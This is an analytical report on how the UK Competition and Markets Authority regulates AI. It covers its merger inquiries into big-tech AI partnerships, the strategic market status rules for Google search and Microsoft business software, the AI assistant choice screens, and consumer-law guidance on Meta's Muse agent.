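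*Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, supplied it with compute and had consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

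### One deal at a time

Internal documents gave the CMA a more accurate picture of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI than the contracts alone, which would have understated it, or news reports of Altman's return, which might have overstated it. The documents also led the CMA to question what both companies had first told it about Microsoft's consent rights. Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning because the CMA removed many of the most important details at the companies' request.

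The cases show much less about the combined effect of many deals. The CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments, but in a merger case it asks whether one deal changes control of one business. In the Google case, it treated Amazon's presence as a reason to doubt that Google had much influence over Anthropic. That reasoning makes sense as a test of Google's control, but it doesn't address whether competition suffers when two companies that develop their own models both finance a rival and supply its compute. A set of deals could weaken competition even if none of them gave anyone material influence, and the five decisions don't rule that out.

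### The argument over the outcomes

In January 2025 the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, who had once run Amazon's UK business. Within weeks, the CMA dropped the OpenAI case after spending more than a year on it. Ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and Foxglove, a campaign group that takes legal action against technology companies, saw the decision as a retreat under that pressure.

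Ministers did put pressure on the CMA. The Department for Business and Trade's later consultation document, *Refining our competition regime*, said the CMA had "emphatically answered" their call to regulators. But the CMA had decided the other four cases, all without intervening, before Bokkerink left as chair. Joel Bamford, its executive director of mergers, signed the OpenAI decision as well as the earlier ones on Mistral, Amazon and Google. Microsoft also loosened its compute terms the month the chair changed, which gives the CMA a legal explanation for the timing. Still, the line between high influence and control is a matter of judgement, and so much of the evidence is redacted that outsiders cannot rule out that political pressure affected where the CMA drew it.

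Businesses had the opposite complaint. Macfarlanes asked why the Microsoft/OpenAI inquiry, which was mainly about jurisdiction, had taken 15 months. According to the CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day. Phase 1's limit of 40 working days applies only to the formal inquiry, so it did not cover the months before. The CMA blamed the partnership's complexity and changing terms for the delay. Companies can also cause delays. In the Inflection case, the CMA extended its four-month deadline partly because the parties had failed to comply with its demands for information.

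The CMA responded to both sides that it had applied the law and found no jurisdiction. Bamford defended the reviews, telling the press that the Google decision provided "greater clarity for businesses and their investors", the East Anglian Daily Times reported. Anthropic welcomed that decision and stressed that it was an independent company. The decisions clarify some matters, such as when a cloud contract may create influence, but an investor could not work out from them how much influence would amount to control.

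### What has changed since

When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of the new company and give up its right of first refusal on compute. A stake of that size points to material influence, which Microsoft already had. Giving up the compute right makes de facto control less likely. The CMA can still examine later changes, because its decision covers only the partnership "in its current form". It can also investigate Microsoft's business software under its digital markets powers without finding a merger.

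The government wants to narrow the jurisdiction tests. At present the CMA may calculate a share of supply using value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature". Proposals announced on 20 January 2026 would remove that last option, according to the law firm Wiggin. The CMA would also have to assess material influence using a fixed set of factors, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Sub-committees of the CMA's board would replace the independent experts who now decide phase 2 cases, which has raised concerns about independence.

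Lawyers disagree about how much the new tests would change. Cleary Gottlieb complained in its *Response to DBT competition reform consultation* that the CMA had stretched the existing tests to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK, and said the proposals did not go far enough. Slaughter and May said in its *Response to DBT consultation on refining the UK competition regime* that the changes to both tests would do little more than codify current practice. The consumer group Which? (2026) thought several of the proposals lacked evidence. The CMA supported "the vast majority" of the package in its own response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, published on 10 March 2026.

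The King's Speech that May included a Competition Reform Bill, but the Starmer government, which had proposed the changes, ended in 2026 while the Department for Business and Trade was still analysing the responses. In the Inflection case the CMA relied on website visits, and under a closed list it would have to argue that these are a "quantity". If the fixed factors for material influence leave out dependence on a supplier, the CMA could also lose its main basis for reviewing partnerships in which the large firm has few votes but provides most of the compute.

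## How the CMA regulates AI in search, business software and personal assistants

The CMA warned in 2024 that large firms could favour their own AI in products people already use every day. Since 2025 it has investigated two such products, Google's search engine and Microsoft's business software, and applied consumer law to a third, Meta's personal AI agent.

### Google search and the Gemini assistant

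The CMA opened its investigation of Google search on 14 January 2025 and gave Google strategic market status on 10 October. The CMA's clearest evidence was Google's share of more than 90% among traditional search engines, a figure that excludes assistants such as ChatGPT.

The CMA hired an agency to do qualitative research on how people use assistants to search the web. It added a few questions to a survey about mobile phones instead of commissioning a full consumer survey for the case, according to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services* (2025). Qualitative research can explain why someone prefers an assistant, but it does not reliably show how many people do.

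The CMA also had to judge whether Google's power would last, because a designation runs for five years. Its proposed decision of June 2025 expected assistants to have a limited effect, because people would probably keep using them alongside ordinary search for some time and Google was developing its own. The CCIA's *Google Search SMS designation response* (2025) called the first argument backward, because if people can move freely between the two, a better assistant can win searches from Google one at a time. Google also complained that the CMA's assessment of assistants was incomplete. Which? (2025) supported designation but conceded that nobody can be certain how markets will develop over five years.

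The CCIA is right that assistants can grow more easily when people use both services, but Google could still dominate the searches that remain. The CMA can measure current market shares, study defaults and ask customers how hard it is to switch, but it cannot determine from this evidence how people will search in 2030.

The designation covers the AI features inside Google search, including AI Overviews (summaries that appear above ordinary results) and AI Mode (a version of search that works like a chat). It excludes the Gemini assistant, which Google offers as a separate product. In the CMA's *Summary of Google's oral representations*, Google argues that the CMA should reconsider this exclusion only if there is persuasive evidence that the relevant facts have changed.

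That boundary has since become harder to draw. In May 2026 Google moved AI Mode to its Gemini 3.5 Flash model and redesigned the search box (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*). Google also made it simpler to go from an ordinary search into a conversation. The CMA can now write rules for a conversation with a Gemini model in AI Mode, but not for a similar conversation in the Gemini assistant.

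In January 2026 the CMA proposed four conduct requirements for Google search. By 5 December it had imposed three of them.

| Conduct requirement | Status | Deadline for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Imposed 3 June 2026 | Main duties from 3 December 2026, all changes by early March 2027 |
| Fair ranking | Imposed 17 June 2026 | Mid-December 2026 |
| Data portability | Imposed 17 June 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
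| User choice | Proposed, with a decision expected by the end of 2026 | None yet |

### Publishers and AI answers

Publishers have long let Google copy their pages because search results send readers back to them. An AI Overview may answer the reader's question on the results page, in which case the publisher supplies the material but gets no visit. A newspaper that depends on Google for readers can't easily object.

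The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) lists five duties that are meant to change this. If a newspaper wants to keep its articles out of AI Overviews, Google must give it effective controls for doing so and may not punish it by ranking it lower in the ordinary results. The newspaper can also stop Google from using its articles to fine-tune AI models, an option the CMA added after consultation.

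If the newspaper decides to stay in, Google must take reasonable steps to credit it accurately and give readers a clear way to reach the original article. Google must also supply detailed figures on how people engage with the newspaper's content in AI features, which should help the newspaper work out what staying in is worth. Google's remaining two duties are to publish clear explanations of how it uses publishers' content in its generative AI and how it approaches attribution.

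According to Rijo, the main duties were due to take effect on 3 December 2026. It is unclear whether Google had the controls ready that day. Google has until early March 2027 to finish all the changes and must publish a compliance report every six months for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide.

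Publishers' organisations welcomed the rule but wanted it to go further. *The Tiger Awakes*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, identifies the lack of any payment mechanism as a limit on the rule's practical effect. The Professional Publishers Association (PPA) also complained that publishers cannot accept or refuse each AI feature separately. A magazine that would accept AI Mode but not AI Overviews may have to accept both or neither.

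The right to refuse gives a publisher bargaining power only if Google would be worse off without its content. A large news group may be able to negotiate a payment, but if a small site withdraws, Google can probably answer the same questions from other sites. The CMA has said it may propose further measures to secure a fair exchange of value between Google and publishers.

Other critics thought the CMA had gone too far. Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) argued that some of the January proposals would have disproportionate effects on users, publishers and the company's ability to invest in the UK. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, warned that an opt-out could make AI answers worse and argued that disputes over the use of copyrighted material belong in intellectual property law. It also objected to singling out one company while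 other AI developers remain subject only to general law.

No CMA rule comes closer to regulating the development of models than the fine-tuning option. It lets a publisher withhold its articles, but neither the conduct requirements nor consumer law limits the size of the models Google may train or sets tests that those models must pass before release.

### The same complaint about Meta

The CMA could not use a conduct requirement when publishers raised a similar problem with Meta, because Meta does not have strategic market status. Instead, the CMA opened an investigation under the Competition Act 1998 on 30 October 2026. The investigation concerns new commercial terms that could let Meta collect content from the websites of businesses that use its services, and use that content in its own products, including AI features, without giving those businesses a choice.

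The CMA must first establish that Meta is dominant in a UK market and then that its terms abuse that position (CMA, 2026). With Google, it had to show market power only once, at designation, and could then write rules without finding abuse. The older law still had some effect. After talks with the CMA, Meta postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November, and two days before the investigation opened it paused them altogether to consult industry groups. Meta said it welcomed the chance to explain its approach (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers' content for AI*). The CMA's board will consider the next candidates for strategic market status in spring 2027.

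### Ranking and search data

Like publishers, other businesses depend on Google. A hotel or a shop can lose customers if it drops down the results, and businesses told the CMA that Google changed its rankings without giving them enough notice or any effective way to complain. Under the fair ranking requirement, Google must rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The CMA applied this to AI Overviews as well as ordinary results, so it also affects which businesses Google's AI mentions. Google must also explain how its rankings work, give notice of significant changes and deal with complaints.

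The requirement does not apply to advertisements, and it lets Google choose its ranking method. That makes sense for a service that changes often, but it leaves room for argument about what counts as objective. SCiDA (2026), an academic project on digital competition, reported that participants in the CMA's roundtables feared Google would interpret vague duties in whatever way affected competition least. Businesses need not rely on the CMA alone to settle such arguments, since Steptoe points out that a company that loses money because Google breaks a conduct requirement can sue for damages.

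The data portability requirement is more modest. It requires Google to keep offering a tool it already provides voluntarily, which lets people send their search history to another service, such as one that offers discounts or travel suggestions. Unlike European Union law, it does not give competing search engines access to Google's data on queries and clicks.

### Does ChatGPT belong on a search choice screen?

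A choice screen prompts people to pick a search service instead of leaving them with a default. Google already shows one on Android phones. The CMA wants to make that screen a legal requirement and have Google add one to its Chrome browser. The CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary* estimates that showing the screen in Chrome on desktop computers and Apple's mobile devices would reach another 15–35 million users.

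In September 2026 the CMA revised the proposal so that AI assistants could appear too. It cited Google's recent changes to search and signs that more people were searching with assistants. The evidence of use is reasonable, though it comes partly from surveys that do not measure how often people use assistants instead of Google. Which? (2026) found that just over half of the UK adults it surveyed in September 2025 used AI search tools in their personal lives.

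People would see the screen when they first set up a new Android phone or opened Chrome, and could not skip it. It would show up to 12 services. If more than 12 qualified, the five most popular would get a place and a random draw would fill the other seven. Users could try a new service for at least a week before committing to it. They would also get a prompt once a year, which they could skip.

An AI assistant would have to meet criteria on general search, technical quality and security to appear on Google's search screens. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans* that ChatGPT is not guaranteed a place. Google would assess applicants every six months and report its decisions to the CMA.

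EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports Google's argument that assistants fall outside the activity for which the CMA designated the company. Google also says they could push smaller search engines off the screen and send less traffic to publishers. Several publishers' groups had similarly argued, in response to the January proposal, that if Gemini is not part of general search, ChatGPT should not appear on a search screen.

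The two decisions are easier to reconcile than these critics suggest. A designation depends on where Google has entrenched power, while a choice screen should list any service people might reasonably use instead of Google search. ChatGPT can compete with Google search even if Google has no entrenched power in assistants.

The publishers' practical worry is more serious. The News Media Association said that assistants send very few readers to websites and that some AI services ignore publishers' technical instructions not to copy their pages. If the screen moves people from Google to ChatGPT, the publisher requirement will protect less of what they read. The association wants assistants kept off the screen until the designation covers Gemini. The CMA (2026) proposed requiring every service on the screen to attribute publishers' content fairly, but attribution protects publishers much less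 than the opt-out they have from Google.

OpenAI supports including assistants and points out that Google's own search engine already runs on AI models. It objects to Google deciding on applications from its competitors, and wants clearer rules and quick oversight by the CMA.

DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, is concerned that the CMA would measure popularity for the first six months by counting downloads from Google's app store. People download assistants for many purposes besides search, so this count could give ChatGPT and similar apps the best places on the choice screen. DuckDuckGo says people in France chose it three times as often once it reached the top five on a choice screen there. Another respondent's *Submission to the Competition and Markets Authority* proposes separate screens for search engines and chatbots to avoid the problem.

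All this may matter less than the participants suppose, because studies cited by ICLE found that earlier choice screens had modest and short-lived effects. DuckDuckGo's experience is compatible with those findings, since a good position can make a big difference to one small company while barely reducing Google's share. The CMA was still analysing the responses in early November (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*).

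### Microsoft's office software and Copilot

On 14 May 2026, the CMA opened an investigation of Microsoft that covers a group of connected products: office programs, operating systems for personal computers and servers, databases and security software. In October, the CMA said that more than a million UK businesses and public bodies use these products (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). Copilot works inside many of them.

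The CMA is considering whether bundling, default settings and limited interoperability (how well one company's software works with another's) make it harder for customers to change supplier. For example, a firm might already pay for Word, Excel and Teams. Microsoft includes a version of Copilot in the price and switches it on by default. If an outside assistant cannot get equally good access to the firm's documents and email, it will give worse answers about them, even if it uses a better model. The firm would have to pay extra for something that works less well, so it keeps Copilot.

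One competitor told the CMA that this was a real problem. In *Anonymous provider of AI services* (2026), it supported the investigation and pointed out that many Microsoft licences include Copilot Chat at no extra charge. It also highlighted Microsoft's position in programming tools. In a 2025 survey of developers, 88.1% of respondents used GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code.

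A competitor would benefit if Microsoft's bundle were weakened, and there is a good case for some of what Microsoft does. Customers get an assistant without buying it separately, and it is more useful because it can read their files. It is harder to know how many of them would choose a different assistant if it had the same access. The CMA's customer research should help, but many firms have only recently begun to use AI assistants, so their habits may change.

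On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status. *UK regulator targets Microsoft's business software over competition concerns* (The News International, 2026) reports that the CMA found Microsoft had strong positions in five core areas of software. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reports that the CMA cited barriers to switching and is also examining bundling and the position of Copilot's rivals. Possible measures include limiting how Microsoft bundles its products and making it easier for other developers to connect to them.

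Microsoft and others had until 13 November to comment in writing, and the CMA's timetable also allowed Microsoft to put its case to the decision-makers in person. The CMA published the written responses on 2 December. It has until 13 February 2027 to decide whether to designate Microsoft, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Designation alone would not change anything for Copilot's competitors. After designating Google, the CMA took almost eight months to impose the first conduct requirement on it, and at that pace it would impose the first one on Microsoft in October 2027.

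The CMA has been more hesitant about cloud services, through which Microsoft and Amazon rent computing power to AI developers. In March 2026 it decided not to prioritise SMS investigations of either company's cloud business. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) asks whether the CMA is making enough use of its new powers. The CMA can still examine how Microsoft licenses its software for use in the cloud as part of the business software case, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*.

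### AI agents and Meta's Muse

In 2026 the CMA also published guidance on how consumer law applies to AI agents, products that can carry out tasks for people somewhat independently. In its 24 November statement on Muse, the CMA explained what the law requires of companies that supply agents for private use.

Suppliers must make people aware of an agent's risks and limitations when they sign up. During use, customers need to understand what may happen if they give the agent more of their information or let it do more without asking, and they must be able to change those settings easily. The terms and conditions have to match the advertising and should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. If an agent books the wrong flight, for example, the customer should not learn only then that she has to pay for it.

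Meta had told the CMA of its plans several weeks before the launch. After discussions, Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not say which clauses changed, so outsiders cannot judge how much consumers gained. Still, the CMA secured the changes before anyone in the UK had signed up, much faster than it could have by designating Meta and then imposing a conduct requirement.

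The CMA is still in discussions with Meta and plans to watch how Muse works in practice. It will learn more about an agent's mistakes from users than from reading terms and conditions before a launch. The CMA and the regulators for data protection, financial services and communications have set up an online form where users of Muse and other agents can report their experiences. The CMA advises users to check an agent's permissions regularly and suggests that some may prefer to start with limited use.
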